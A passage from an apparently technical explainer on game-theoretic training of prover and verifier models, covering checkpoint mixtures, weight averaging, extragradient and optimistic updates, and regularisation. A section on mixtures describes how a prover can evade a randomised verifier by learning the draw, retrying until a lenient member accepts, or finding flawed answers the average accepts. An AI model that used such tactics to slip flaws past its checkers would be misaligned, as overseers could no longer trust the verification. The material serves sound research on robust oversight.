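The payoff is linear in the probability of checking A, but not in w. If the second weight had been −10, the weight average would have been exactly at the equilibrium, but only because of a symmetry that no training procedure guarantees. Larger networks have the further problem that swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, but averaging the original and swapped weights merges the two units and can produce a network that behaves quite differently from both.

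### Which theorem covers which object

If a player's strategy is a probability distribution over networks, and its payoff is the expected payoff under that distribution, then the payoff is linear in the distribution. The Jensen inequalities therefore become equalities for any f, whether or not it is convex in the weights. The uniform mixtures over the two players' past networks have a gap of exactly (R₁ + R₂)/T, where regret now compares each player with the best single network it could have used throughout.

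The regret-to-average proof covers mixtures of neural networks, but it assumes low regret, and nobody has a general guarantee that gradient training of deep networks achieves this. The bound D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2 relies on convexity in the weights. Without it, gradient steps can leave a network stuck at a poor setting, and its regret then grows in proportion to T.

An output average has the same guarantee as the mixture if the loss is convex in the predicted probability. For verifiers, the important case is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the truth. Suppose K past verifiers assign the probabilities v₁, …, v_K to a correct answer being correct. Picking one of them at random gives an expected loss of −(1/K) Σ ln vₖ, while the output average has loss −ln((1/K) Σ vₖ). Since −ln is convex, the second loss is no larger than the first, by Jensen's inequality. The same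 argument with 1 − vₖ covers wrong answers.

The inequality holds for each answer and message separately, so it holds against every prover, including one that has adapted to the verifiers. For example, if two verifiers give a wrong answer a 90% and a 10% chance of being correct, their losses are 2.30 and 0.11. Picking one verifier at random gives an average loss of 1.20, while using their average probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69.

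This advantage can disappear once the verifier has to accept or reject. Suppose three verifiers assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 to a wrong answer, and each accepts anything above 0.5. A verifier drawn at random accepts the wrong answer a third of the time, but the output average accepts it every time because the averaged probability is 0.53.

Output averaging also needs care when a model produces a sequence, as a language-model prover does. Suppose one model always writes "A A" and another always writes "B B", but the second would continue with B after an A. Averaging their next-symbol probabilities step by step produces "A B" a quarter of the time, which neither model ever writes. Reproducing the mixture requires weighting each model by the probability it gave to the text so far. Algorithms for sequential games such as poker face the same issue. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence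 in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard representation, which multiplies a player's action probabilities along each path. Payoffs are linear in these products, so one averages the products rather than the individual probabilities.

No theorem of this kind covers the weight average of a neural network. Applying Jensen's inequality to the weights would require the loss to be convex in the weights, which it is not for deep networks. Shugart and Altschuler call the averaged iterates of GANs "nonsensical models", but experiments have given more favorable results, as shown below.

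### When a mixture protects, and what it costs

The mixture's guarantee assumes that the prover chooses its answer before the draw. The verifier can publish its probabilities, because the exploitability calculation already assumes the prover knows them, but it must keep the result of the draw secret. If the prover learns that it is facing "always A", it hides the flaw in B, and the verifier misses it.

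Letting the prover retry without penalty is just as damaging. Suppose the verifier in the inspection example redraws from the even mixture at every attempt, and the prover may try again after each rejection. The chance that the verifier catches ten attempts in a row is 1 in 1,024. Drawing once and keeping the same model is worse, because a prover caught in A will always succeed by trying B.

A larger mixture has the same weakness even if only a few of its members are lenient. If one verifier in a hundred accepts a flawed answer, the answer gets through 1% of the time on the first attempt and 63% of the time within a hundred attempts. The designer therefore has to penalise failed attempts, for example by closing the question after the first one. These problems affect any verifier that relies on chance, including a single network that randomises its checks. Averaging the verifiers' outputs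 gives the same verdict on an answer every time, so resubmitting it gains nothing, but the prover can still search for a different flawed answer that the average accepts.

Storage is another obstacle. A verifier with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 14 GB, so a thousand checkpoints take up 14 TB. The mixture needs only one model run per query, but the server must have every model ready or load one on demand. An output average over K models needs K runs per query. Keeping only a random subset of the checkpoints reduces storage for both methods and the number of runs for the output average. Against any one fixed prover, the catch rate of 100 randomly chosen checkpoints typically differs from that of the full mixture by at most 5 percentage points, though a prover that knows which checkpoints remain can exploit their weaknesses.

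Another option is to train one more network to imitate the average. Deep CFR, a neural version of a standard poker algorithm, does this, but Ren and colleagues object that the extra network introduces its own errors. They also point out that a plain average includes the weak strategies from early training, which is why many such algorithms give later strategies more weight. A trainer can also avoid deploying the mixture and use it only as an opponent, by training the verifier against past provers.

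### Averaged weights in GAN generators

Weight averaging has none of these costs, since it needs one extra copy of the parameters during training and one ordinary model afterwards. The usual form is the exponential moving average (EMA), which updates the averaged weights θ′ after every training step:

θ′ ← βθ′ + (1 − β)θ

Older weights fade out over about 1/(1 − β) steps, so β = 0.999 averages over roughly the last thousand. In *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*, Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018) showed that this average doesn't converge on xy in continuous time. It keeps cycling around the equilibrium, but with a much smaller amplitude, which tends to zero as β approaches 1.

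The averaged strategies swing less when the averaging window is long compared with a rotation. Under alternating GDA with a small step size η, they swing about (1 − β)/√((1 − β)² + η²) times as far as the current strategies. With β = 0.999 and η = 0.1, the window covers many turns, and the averaged strategies swing only 1% as far. With the same β and η = 0.001, the window covers only a fraction of a turn, and they still swing 71% as far. The moving average doesn't stabilize a run that spirals outwards. Yazıcı and colleagues proved that near an equilibrium the averaged sequence is stable exactly when the underlying training is.

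In their experiments, they averaged only the generator's weights, outside the training loop, so averaging did not affect training. They trained several GANs with alternating Adam updates for up to 500,000 generator steps, at least three times per setting, evaluated them every 10,000 steps, and reported the best score. The table lists the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares feature statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. Uniform averaging started at step 100,000.

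| Training set | No averaging | EMA, β = 0.9999 | Uniform average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.84 | 12.56 | 16.59 |
| STL-10 | 22.33 | 19.64 | 26.11 |
| ImageNet (32 × 32 pixels) | 24.59 | 21.83 | 26.77 |

The moving average helped on every dataset. Choosing the best checkpoint probably understates its advantage, because the unaveraged generator fluctuates more and so benefits more from a lucky evaluation. On CIFAR-10 the score improved steadily as β rose from 0.9 to 0.9999. On a toy dataset with 16 clusters, the unaveraged generator kept losing some clusters as it recovered others, whereas the averaged generator covered the clusters much more evenly.

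Uniform averaging, the form that the convex-concave theorem covers, did worse than no averaging on two of the three datasets. On CIFAR-10, it failed outright when Yazıcı and colleagues started averaging at the first step. Their explanation is that the generator moves between regions of weight space during training, and averaging across regions gives worse models.

This ranking doesn't always hold. *A Variational Inequality Perspective* compares the methods on CIFAR-10 by inception score (higher is better), with five runs per method. For a residual network with a gradient penalty and alternating Adam, uniform averaging raised the score from 7.57 to 8.01, while the moving average raised it only to 7.66. For a smaller network with weight clipping and simultaneous Adam, uniform averaging lowered the score from 6.05 to 5.85, about as much as scores varied between runs. Yazıcı and colleagues also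 got higher inception scores from uniform averaging on residual networks with a gradient penalty, but nearly equal FID.

Weight averaging probably works because the weights in a short window lie close together. Over small distances, a network's output is approximately linear in its weights, so the averaged weights produce nearly the average of the outputs, with an error that grows with the square of the spread between checkpoints. On this account, a weight average over a short window approximates an output average with less computation, and it fails once the window spans weights that are far apart.

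### Averaged weights in adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarially trained image classifiers resemble a verifier more than generators do, because they have to withstand attacks after training. During training, an attacker changes each image slightly to cause a mistake, and the classifier learns to label the changed image correctly. Researchers then attack the finished network and report its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still labels correctly. The attack serves as an approximate best response, although it is a fixed procedure run afresh on each batch, not a second network that learns. The results below are mostly for CIFAR-10, with an attacker that may change each colour value by up to 8/255.

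*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports sizeable gains in robustness from a moving average of the weights. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports a gain of about 1 percentage point from the same technique for one wide residual network, measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

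The averaged model can still get worse as training continues. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, trained a 36-million-parameter network for 400 epochs with a decay of 0.999 and cut the learning rate tenfold two-thirds of the way through. After the cut, the current network's robust accuracy kept rising on training images but fell on test images, a problem known as robust overfitting. The averaged network was more robust, but it also declined because the earlier, better weights gradually lost their influence on the average.

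Rebuffi and colleagues then tested whether averaging helps more when successive checkpoints stay equally strong. MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, prevented the decline. Without averaging, the MixUp network's best robust accuracy was clearly lower than that of a network trained with ordinary cropping, but with averaging it was higher. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, gained the most, 3.06 percentage points over the averaged baseline. They attribute these gains to averaging checkpoints that have the same overall accuracy but make different individual mistakes. They also saw accuracy dip just after the learning-rate cut and traced this to averaging very different weights, which fits the explanation based on distance.

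*MEAT* (2024) confirmed the weaker side of the result on a smaller network. Weight averaging raised the best robust accuracy, but accuracy then fell as fast as in ordinary adversarial training. *MEAT* proposes replacing the mean of the weights with a median.

Results are most mixed for fast adversarial training, which saves computation by using an attack with one gradient step. It suffers from catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to stronger attacks suddenly collapses while the classifier still resists the attack it trains on. Two studies added a moving average to a standard single-step method. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) found a limited gain, and the averaged network still collapsed. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) found no improvement.

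The most recent result, Pan's (2026) *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, explains much of this. Pan retrained an 18-layer network with a single-step attack and saved the current weights and their moving average (decay 0.9995) every 100 batches. Within one such interval, the current network's accuracy against a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while its accuracy on unmodified images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network's accuracy against the ten-step attack stayed between 44% and 46% throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness, so the training gradient gave almost no push back toward the average.

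The moving average mainly delays the collapse. In four of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from an existing benchmark, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights. In the other seven, it had not collapsed by the end of training. Using a different decay or testing the average later in the run could easily give the negative results of 2023. Pan also reports that the averaged network loses its advantage unless one recomputes the statistics of its batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations inside the network.

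Pan reset the current weights to their average whenever robustness on held-out images dropped sharply. On CIFAR-10, a modified training method collapsed in half of its runs without the reset and in none of four runs with it. The reset failed with the plain single-step attack, because in that case the weights drift steadily in one direction and the average follows them. These results come from one author's preprint and cover only image classifiers of modest size. The relevant detail for a verifier is that the collapse did not show up under the training attack, and only a stronger attack revealed the difference between the current and the averaged weights.

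## How do extragradient and optimistic updates bring the final model to the equilibrium?

Extragradient (EG) and optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA) change the training step so that the players' current strategies approach the equilibrium, whereas averaging leaves the players circling and corrects the result afterwards. Under plain gradient descent-ascent (GDA), each player follows its gradient at the current pair of strategies, and that gradient is out of date as soon as the opponent moves. EG and OGDA instead follow an estimate of the gradient at the pair the players are about to reach.

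### The two updates

Write g for the minimiser's gradient ∂f/∂x and h for the maximiser's gradient ∂f/∂y. One EG step of size η works as follows:

1. Compute g and h at the current pair (xₜ, yₜ).
2. Take a trial step to x′ = xₜ − ηg and y′ = yₜ + ηh.
3. Compute the gradients g′ and h′ at the trial pair.
4. Go back to (xₜ, yₜ) and take the real step from there: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηg′ and yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + ηh′.

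The algorithm uses the trial pair only to compute gradients, then discards it. If the strategies are constrained, the algorithm projects onto the allowed set after both the trial step and the real step.

In the inspection example with η = 0.1, suppose that the verifier checks A with probability p = 0.9 and the prover hides the flaw there with probability q = 0.7. The trial step is the GDA step worked out earlier, to p = 0.94 and q = 0.62. At the trial pair, the prover still favours A but less strongly, so the verifier has less reason to check it, and the real step raises p only to 0.924. It lowers q to 0.612. Although p has still moved away from 1/2, the pair's distance from the equilibrium has fallen from 0.447 to 0.439, whereas GDA would have raised it to 0.456.

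OGDA saves the second gradient computation by reusing an old one:

1. Compute gₜ and hₜ at the current pair.
2. Move to xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 2ηgₜ + ηgₜ₋₁ and yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + 2ηhₜ − ηhₜ₋₁.
3. Keep gₜ and hₜ for the next step.

The first step has no previous gradient, so one can use the current gradient in its place, which gives an ordinary GDA step. The formula is easier to understand as xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η[gₜ + (gₜ − gₜ₋₁)]. The expression in brackets is a forecast of the next gradient, assuming it will change by as much as it did in the last step.

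Daskalakis and colleagues give a more general form in which the player moves along gₜ + Mₜ₊₁ − Mₜ, where Mₜ₊₁ is any prediction of the next gradient. Setting Mₜ₊₁ = gₜ gives the update above, and they also tried a running average and a discounted average of past gradients. They use predictions because a follow-the-regularised-leader player that knew its next gradient in advance would have regret that doesn't grow with the length of the game, and a good prediction should come close to that.

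### Extragradient on f = xy

As before, it helps to write the pair as one complex number zₜ = xₜ + iyₜ. A GDA step multiplies it by 1 + iη. The EG trial point is therefore (1 + iη)zₜ, and the real step adds iη times the trial point to the starting point:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + iη(1 + iη)zₜ = (1 − η² + iη)zₜ

The squared size of this multiplier is

(1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴,

which is below 1 whenever η is between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1 it is 0.9901, so the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by about 0.5% per step and reaches 0.7% of its starting value after 1,000 steps. GDA with the same step size ends up 145 times farther away than it started.

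At η = 1 the multiplier is exactly i, so EG rotates the pair by 90 degrees at each step without getting closer to the equilibrium. Beyond η = 1 it diverges. EG converges fastest at η = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, where each step cuts the distance by 13%.

For a bilinear game with many variables, Golowich and colleagues write the same update as multiplication by the matrix I − ηA + (ηA)², where A contains the coefficients of the players' gradients. As with GDA, the game splits into separate copies of xy, each scaled by a singular value σ, and the squared multiplier in each copy is 1 − η²σ² + η⁴σ⁴. The largest σ limits the step size, and with small steps the copy with the smallest σ converges most slowly.

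### OGDA on f = xy

The OGDA update on the same game is

zₜ₊₁ = (1 + 2iη)zₜ − iηzₜ₋₁.

Each new point depends on the two before it, so one looks for solutions that multiply by a constant λ at every step. Substituting zₜ = λᵗ gives the characteristic equation

λ² − (1 + 2iη)λ + iη = 0.

Its discriminant is (1 + 2iη)² − 4iη, which simplifies to 1 − 4η² because the imaginary parts cancel. The roots are

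λ = 1/2 + iη ± (1/2)√(1 − 4η²).

For η up to 1/2 the square root is a real number, and the squared sizes of the two roots work out to

|λ|² = (1 ± √(1 − 4η²))/2.

Both roots have size below 1, so OGDA converges to the equilibrium from every start. At η = 0.1 the sizes are 0.995 and 0.10. The small root's contribution vanishes within a few steps, so the large root determines the convergence rate. After 1,000 steps the distance is 0.6% of its starting value, slightly smaller than with EG, and OGDA uses half as many gradients.

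For η above 1/2, the formula for the roots changes, and the root with the larger magnitude reaches the unit circle at η = 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. OGDA therefore needs a smaller step size than EG to guarantee convergence on this game.

In the inspection example, a learning rate of 0.05 gives an effective step of 0.1. If both players start at 0.6, as in the earlier table of GDA runs, p is within 0.001 of 1/2 after 1,000 OGDA steps. A prover that knows the verifier's strategy could then get at most 50.1% of its flaws through, so the last verifier can be deployed without averaging.

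### The method that both approximate

The proximal point method is an older algorithm, from Martinet (1970) and Rockafellar (1976), that uses the gradient at the new point exactly:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η · ∂f/∂x (xₜ₊₁, yₜ₊₁)
yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η · ∂f/∂y (xₜ₊₁, yₜ₊₁)

The new pair appears on both sides of the proximal update, so each step requires solving for it. Equivalently, the new pair is the equilibrium of a modified game in which each player is also penalized by its squared distance from its current position, divided by 2η. On f = xy, solving the equations by hand gives the multiplier 1/(1 − iη). Its size is 1/√(1 + η²), the inverse of GDA's growth factor, because a proximal step on this game is a GDA step run backwards in time. With the same step size, the proximal method ends 145 times closer to the equilibrium after the number of steps that takes GDA 145 times farther away. It converges for every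 positive step size.

For neural networks the method is impractical, since each step would be a training problem of its own. Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, showed that EG and OGDA are cheap approximations of it. On f = xy one can see this by expanding the proximal multiplier as a series:

1/(1 − iη) = 1 + iη − η² − iη³ + …

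GDA keeps the first two terms of the series and EG keeps the first three. The third term, −η², pulls the players inwards. The EG update also comes from applying repeated substitution to the proximal equations. Guessing that the new pair equals the old one gives the trial step, and substituting the trial pair gives the real step. Further substitutions would add later terms of the series and would each need one more gradient, but at small step sizes they hardly change the distance to the equilibrium.

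Mokhtari and colleagues proved that the difference between one step of EG or OGDA and one proximal step shrinks faster than η² for any smooth f, convex-concave or not. In a bilinear game, a proximal step contracts the distance to the equilibrium by an amount of order η², so for small steps the contraction outweighs the error. GDA's error is also of order η², so the same argument fails for GDA. *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* (2019) uses the same idea to bound the averaged iterates in general convex-concave games.

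For f = xy, the table shows the factor by which each method multiplies the distance to the equilibrium at each step, once any initial effects have died out.

| Step size η | GDA | EG | OGDA | Proximal point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 1.044 | 0.958 | 0.949 | 0.958 |
| 0.5 | 1.118 | 0.901 | 0.707 | 0.894 |
| 0.7 | 1.221 | 0.866 | 1.291 | 0.819 |
| 1.0 | 1.414 | 1.000 | 1.932 | 0.707 |

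The proximal method, EG and OGDA perform almost identically at η = 0.1 but differ greatly at larger steps, where EG and OGDA approximate the proximal method less accurately. At η = 0.5, OGDA even converges faster than the proximal method, but this is particular to a game with only one scale. On a ten-dimensional bilinear game with a condition number of 100, Mokhtari and colleagues found that the proximal method converged fastest, even though they tuned the step sizes of EG and OGDA.

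OGDA can converge even if the factor in its formula is not exactly 2. Mokhtari and colleagues also studied the update xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − αgₜ − β(gₜ − gₜ₋₁), where α sets the size of the step and β the size of the forecast correction, and proved that it converges on bilinear games when β is slightly smaller than α. On f = xy with small steps, the squared size of the main root is approximately 1 + α² − 2αβ, so β must be greater than α/2 for the iterates to converge.

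### How looking ahead turns rotation into an inward pull

On f = xy, as shown earlier, a GDA step follows the tangent and lands outside the circle. The trial point of EG is a little further round and slightly further out than the starting point. The velocity there is perpendicular to the line from the equilibrium to the trial point. Because that line has turned, the velocity points slightly inward when EG applies it at the starting point.

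The same argument works for any smooth game. As before, let V = (∂f/∂x, −∂f/∂y) and let J be its Jacobian. The gradient at the trial point is approximately V − ηJV, so the EG step is

z − ηV + η²JV.

For f = xy, JV = −z, so the correction points straight at the equilibrium. OGDA produces the same term by subtracting η times the change in V since the last step. That change is approximately J times the last movement, or −ηJV.

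Chavdarova, Jordan and Zampetakis (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Saddle-Point Optimizers via High-Resolution Differential Equations*, used the JV term to explain why GDA, EG and OGDA behave very differently even though all three turn into the same differential equation as the step size goes to zero, the one whose solution circles forever on f = xy. They derived more precise equations that keep terms proportional to the step size. The equation for EG contains JV and the one for GDA doesn't. On bilinear games, the solutions of the EG and OGDA equations converge and those of the GDA equation diverge, as the algorithms themselves do.

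Extragradient and optimistic updates damp oscillation less at small learning rates. The players turn around the equilibrium by about η radians per step, but their distance to it shrinks by a fraction of only about η²/2. On f = xy, EG cuts the distance to a tenth in about 460 steps at η = 0.1 and about 46,000 steps at η = 0.01. A full turn brings the players 27% closer at η = 0.1 but only 3% closer at η = 0.01, so lowering the learning rate to calm an oscillating run may make the oscillation last longer.

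The correction can slow convergence in games that GDA can already solve. If the minimiser simply descends a parabola (μ/2)x², JV points outwards and slows it down. With ημ = 0.1, GDA multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by 0.90 per step and EG by 0.91. EG helps when weak curvature is combined with rotation, because it can then take large steps. In the earlier game f = (μ/2)x² + xy − (μ/2)y² with μ = 0.01, GDA needs about 46,000 steps to cut the distance to a tenth, while EG with η = 0.7 needs 15. EG's advantage would be smaller in games with many different scales.

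### Popov's proof for convex-concave games

The calculations so far cover bilinear games with a known solution. Popov proved in 1980 that OGDA converges in every smooth convex-concave game. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) restates the proof in modern notation.

Write z for the pair (x, y), and let G(z) = (∂f/∂x, −∂f/∂y), the same field as V above. Popov's version keeps two sequences, the main points zₜ and the trial points wₜ, and computes gradients only at the trial points. With Gₜ = G(wₜ), each step is

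wₜ = Π(zₜ − ηGₜ₋₁)
zₜ₊₁ = Π(zₜ − ηGₜ)

where Π moves a point to the nearest allowed one. This is EG with a stale gradient in the trial step. When there are no limits on the strategies, wₜ₊₁ = zₜ − 2ηGₜ and zₜ = wₜ + ηGₜ₋₁. Combining them gives wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − 2ηGₜ + ηGₜ₋₁, so the trial points follow exactly the one-line OGDA formula.

The theorem assumes that f is differentiable and convex-concave on a closed convex set, that an equilibrium exists, and that G changes by at most L times the distance moved. If 0 < η < 1/(3L), the points zₜ converge to an equilibrium. The proof tracks the distance to an equilibrium u = (x⋆, y⋆) in five steps.

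**The gradient never points the wrong way.** Convexity in x and concavity in y give

⟨G(z), z − u⟩ ≥ f(x, y⋆) − f(x⋆, y) ≥ 0.

A small step along −G therefore can't have a component away from u. At worst it is perpendicular to the direction of u, as on f = xy, where the inner product is zero.

**One step changes the distance by a forecast error.** Projection never moves a point farther from an allowed point. Together with the definition of wₜ, this leads to

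‖zₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖zₜ − u‖² − ‖zₜ₊₁ − wₜ‖² − ‖wₜ − zₜ‖² − 2η⟨Gₜ − Gₜ₋₁, zₜ₊₁ − wₜ⟩.

Only the last term can increase the distance, and it depends on Gₜ − Gₜ₋₁, the error in using the old gradient to predict the new one. For unconstrained GDA, the corresponding identity is ‖zₜ₊₁ − u‖² = ‖zₜ − u‖² − 2η⟨G(zₜ), zₜ − u⟩ + η²‖G(zₜ)‖². Here the term that increases the distance contains the whole gradient, and on f = xy nothing offsets it.

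**Small steps keep the error small.** The misprediction is at most L times the distance between wₜ₋₁ and wₜ. A route from one to the other passes through zₜ, so the triangle inequality and 2ab ≤ a² + b² bound the harmful term by

ηL‖wₜ − zₜ‖² + 2ηL‖zₜ₊₁ − wₜ‖² + ηL‖zₜ − wₜ₋₁‖².

The last of these squares is the previous step's ‖zₜ₊₁ − wₜ‖² with the index shifted by one, so summing the inequality over many steps gives each such square a total coefficient of −1 + 2ηL + ηL = −(1 − 3ηL). This is negative exactly when η < 1/(3L), which gives Popov's condition. The sum of all squared movements is then finite, the players stay within a bounded region, and their movements shrink to zero.

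The sequence of iterates is bounded, so it comes arbitrarily close to some point z̄ infinitely often. Because the movements vanish, an update that starts at z̄ must stay there, and in a convex-concave game this is true only at an equilibrium. We can therefore repeat the argument with u = z̄, starting from a late step at which the players are already very close to z̄. The summed inequality then keeps them close from that step on, so the whole sequence converges to z̄.

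Players can slow down without converging, as the earlier example of decaying learning rates showed. Popov's step size is constant, however, so the players can slow down only where the projected gradient step is close to zero.

The condition on η is sufficient but not necessary. For f = xy, L is 1 and the theorem covers step sizes up to 1/3, but the roots above show convergence up to 0.58. In the inspection example, L is 2, so any step size below 1/6 works. The theorem assumes exact gradients and gives no rate of convergence. If there are several equilibria, the starting point and the step size determine which one the players reach.

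The various one-gradient methods are identical without constraints but differ with them, as Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-Point Optimization*. Malitsky (2015), for example, proposed a version that projects once per step. A guarantee for one method therefore doesn't automatically cover a codebase that projects at a different point in the update.

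### From Korpelevich to GANs

Korpelevich introduced EG in 1976 and proved that it converges for monotone problems with constraints, which include smooth convex-concave games, but did not give a convergence rate. In 1980, Popov introduced a one-gradient method, which he presented as a modification of the Arrow-Hurwicz method, an older saddle-point algorithm. Nemirovski (2004) showed that the averaged iterates of a family of methods that includes EG converge at a rate of 1/T.

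Chiang and colleagues (2012) and Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013) developed optimistic updates, which use the last gradient as a forecast of the next, while studying online learning against predictable opponents. Daskalakis and colleagues applied this update to GANs in 2017. They proved that in unconstrained bilinear games the last iterate comes within a distance proportional to √η of the equilibrium, where η is the step size. A smaller step tightens this bound but never brings it to zero.

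This was weaker than what Popov had proved 37 years earlier. Orabona explains that Popov's result was not widely known. Liang and Stokes, in *Interaction Matters* (2018), soon removed the remaining error for bilinear games with a square, full-rank payoff matrix, showing that the last iterate converges exponentially fast with a fixed step size that doesn't depend on the target accuracy. Gidel and colleagues independently arrived at a version of Popov's method, which they called "extrapolation from the past".

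*Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) went beyond convex-concave games to cover "coherent" problems, whose solutions are exactly the points that satisfy the first inequality in Popov's proof. Plain mirror descent, a generalisation of gradient descent, can fail to converge on these problems, but adding an extra-gradient step makes it converge on all of them. One example adds a smooth bump to a scaled version of the inspection payoff, which makes it non-convex. Plain mirror descent spirals outwards on this game, while the optimistic version converges. However, coherence is difficult to check for neural networks.

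### What each method costs

EG computes two gradients per player per step, twice as many as GDA or OGDA. On f = xy with η = 0.1, OGDA reaches 0.6% of its starting distance from the equilibrium after 1,000 gradients per player. EG takes only 500 steps with the same number of gradients and reaches 8%. If each method uses its best step size, OGDA needs about 14 gradients to cut the distance to a tenth, and EG needs about 32. But EG remains stable over a wider range of step sizes, which could matter when L is unknown.

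EG and OGDA need similar amounts of extra memory, because EG keeps the starting weights while it evaluates the trial ones and OGDA keeps the previous gradient. With either method, the 14 GB verifier from the storage example needs another 14 GB during training, and the prover needs a stored copy of its own weights or gradient. Optimistic Adam, which Daskalakis and colleagues proposed for image GANs, applies the OGDA formula to the Adam optimiser's rescaled step, so it stores the previous rescaled step as well as Adam's two running averages. After training, EG and OGDA each leave a single ordinary model rather than a mixture of checkpoints.

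### When only one player uses the method

A team may control the verifier's training but not the prover's, so it matters whether EG converges when only one player uses it. On f = xy, it doesn't. The minimiser's gradient is y, which doesn't depend on x. If the maximiser stays still during the trial step, the minimiser's gradient doesn't change, and EG reduces to GDA. If the minimiser instead simulates the maximiser's move, its real step uses yₜ + ηxₜ, which is the maximiser's next value under plain GDA. The result is alternating GDA, which circles forever.

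An optimistic update uses only a player's own past gradients, so one player can adopt it without the other. If the minimiser uses OGDA, the maximiser uses GDA, and both move at once, the characteristic equation is λ(λ − 1)² + η²(2λ − 1) = 0. Its largest roots have a squared size of about 1 + η⁴, so the players still drift outwards, but very slowly. If they take turns, the equation becomes λ² − 2(1 − η²)λ + (1 − η²) = 0, whose roots have a squared size of exactly 1 − η², so the players converge. The table gives the approximate distance from the equilibrium after 1,000 steps at η = 0.1, as a multiple of the starting distance.

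| Players using OGDA | Both move at once | Players take turns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 145 | 1 |
| One | 1.05 | 0.007 |
| Both | 0.006 | 0.00004 |

For f = xy and small steps, the squared distance to the equilibrium changes by a factor of about 1 + η² per step when both players use GDA and update simultaneously. Each optimistic player lowers this factor by about η², and alternating the updates lowers it by about another η². If the players alternate, one optimistic player is therefore enough to bring both to the equilibrium, and it can be either one. Popov's theorem, by contrast, assumes that both players use optimistic updates.

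The benefit of optimism depends on how predictable the opponent is. Against a frozen prover, the verifier's gradient in the inspection example never changes, so 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁ is just gₜ. The verifier therefore moves, as it would under GDA, to always checking the likelier place. At the other extreme, Daskalakis and colleagues warn that training the opponent several times between a player's updates makes the next gradient harder to predict and loses the benefit of optimism. GAN recipes often do this, giving the discriminator five steps for each generator step.

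An opponent may also deliberately act against the forecast. Wei and colleagues note that EG's regret can then grow in proportion to the number of steps, while OGDA remains a no-regret method. So with a suitable step size, an optimistic verifier in the inspection game catches close to half of the flaws or more on average over training, whatever the prover does, but its final strategy may still be easy to exploit.

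## Which other changes make the final model converge?

Extragradient (EG) and optimistic (OGDA) updates use an estimate of the next gradient. Other methods add curvature to the game, pull every step back towards the starting point, have the players play their running averages, or make some step sizes negative. All of these can bring the last iterate to the equilibrium on f = xy, but they require different amounts of computation and their guarantees apply to different games.

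### Regularisation shifts the equilibrium

As shown earlier, plain GDA converges on xy once the trainer adds (μ/2)x² − (μ/2)y², if η is below 2μ/(1 + μ²). This is a favorable case because the penalty pulls both players towards zero, which is already the equilibrium.

Suppose instead that the game is (x − a)(y − b), with its equilibrium z⋆ at (a, b), and that the penalty pulls towards a reference point r. Setting both players' gradients to zero gives a regularised equilibrium whose distance from z⋆ is

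μ/√(1 + μ²) · ‖r − z⋆‖.

At μ = 0.1, the error is about 10% of the distance between the reference and the true equilibrium. Training for longer does not remove it, because GDA is converging to the wrong point. A smaller μ reduces the error, but GDA then needs smaller steps, and the number of steps grows roughly as 1/μ².

Games in which players choose probabilities usually use a different penalty, μ times the KL divergence of each player's strategy from a reference strategy ρ. Each player's best response then plays action a with probability proportional to ρ(a) · exp(payoff of a / μ), so it never puts all its weight on one action. If ρ is uniform, two strategies that are each such a best response to the other form a quantal response equilibrium.

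The shift doesn't show up in the inspection example because the equilibrium there is uniform too. Suppose instead that the verifier earns 3 points for catching a flaw in B and 1 for catching one in A. At equilibrium, the verifier checks A with probability p = 0.75, because the prover hides the flaw there with probability q = 0.75, and the verifier earns 0.75 points on average. The table shows how regularisation changes this game.

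| Game | p | q | Verifier's exploitability, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0 |
| μ = 1, uniform reference | 0.489 | 0.739 | 0.261 |
| μ = 0.1, uniform reference | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.031 |
| μ = 0.1, reference moved to the row above | 0.753 | 0.754 | 0.008 |

### Moving the reference removes the shift

In the last row, the error is proportional to the distance between the reference and the equilibrium, so the trainer can reduce it by solving the regularised game, making the solution the new reference and solving again. For f = xy, each round multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by μ/√(1 + μ²). This procedure is the proximal point method from the previous section with a step size of 1/μ.

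Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, developed this idea into the scheme that later work calls regularised Nash dynamics. They add the penalty to the rewards. If a player uses strategy π and draws action a while its opponent uses π′ and draws a′, the player receives

payoff − μ ln(π(a)/ρ(a)) + μ ln(π′(a′)/ρ′(a′)).

The opponent receives the negative of this, so the game remains zero-sum. In continuous time, follow-the-regularised-leader cycles in the original game but converges in the transformed one. With an entropy regulariser, the KL divergence from the transformed game's equilibrium decays exponentially at rate μ or faster.

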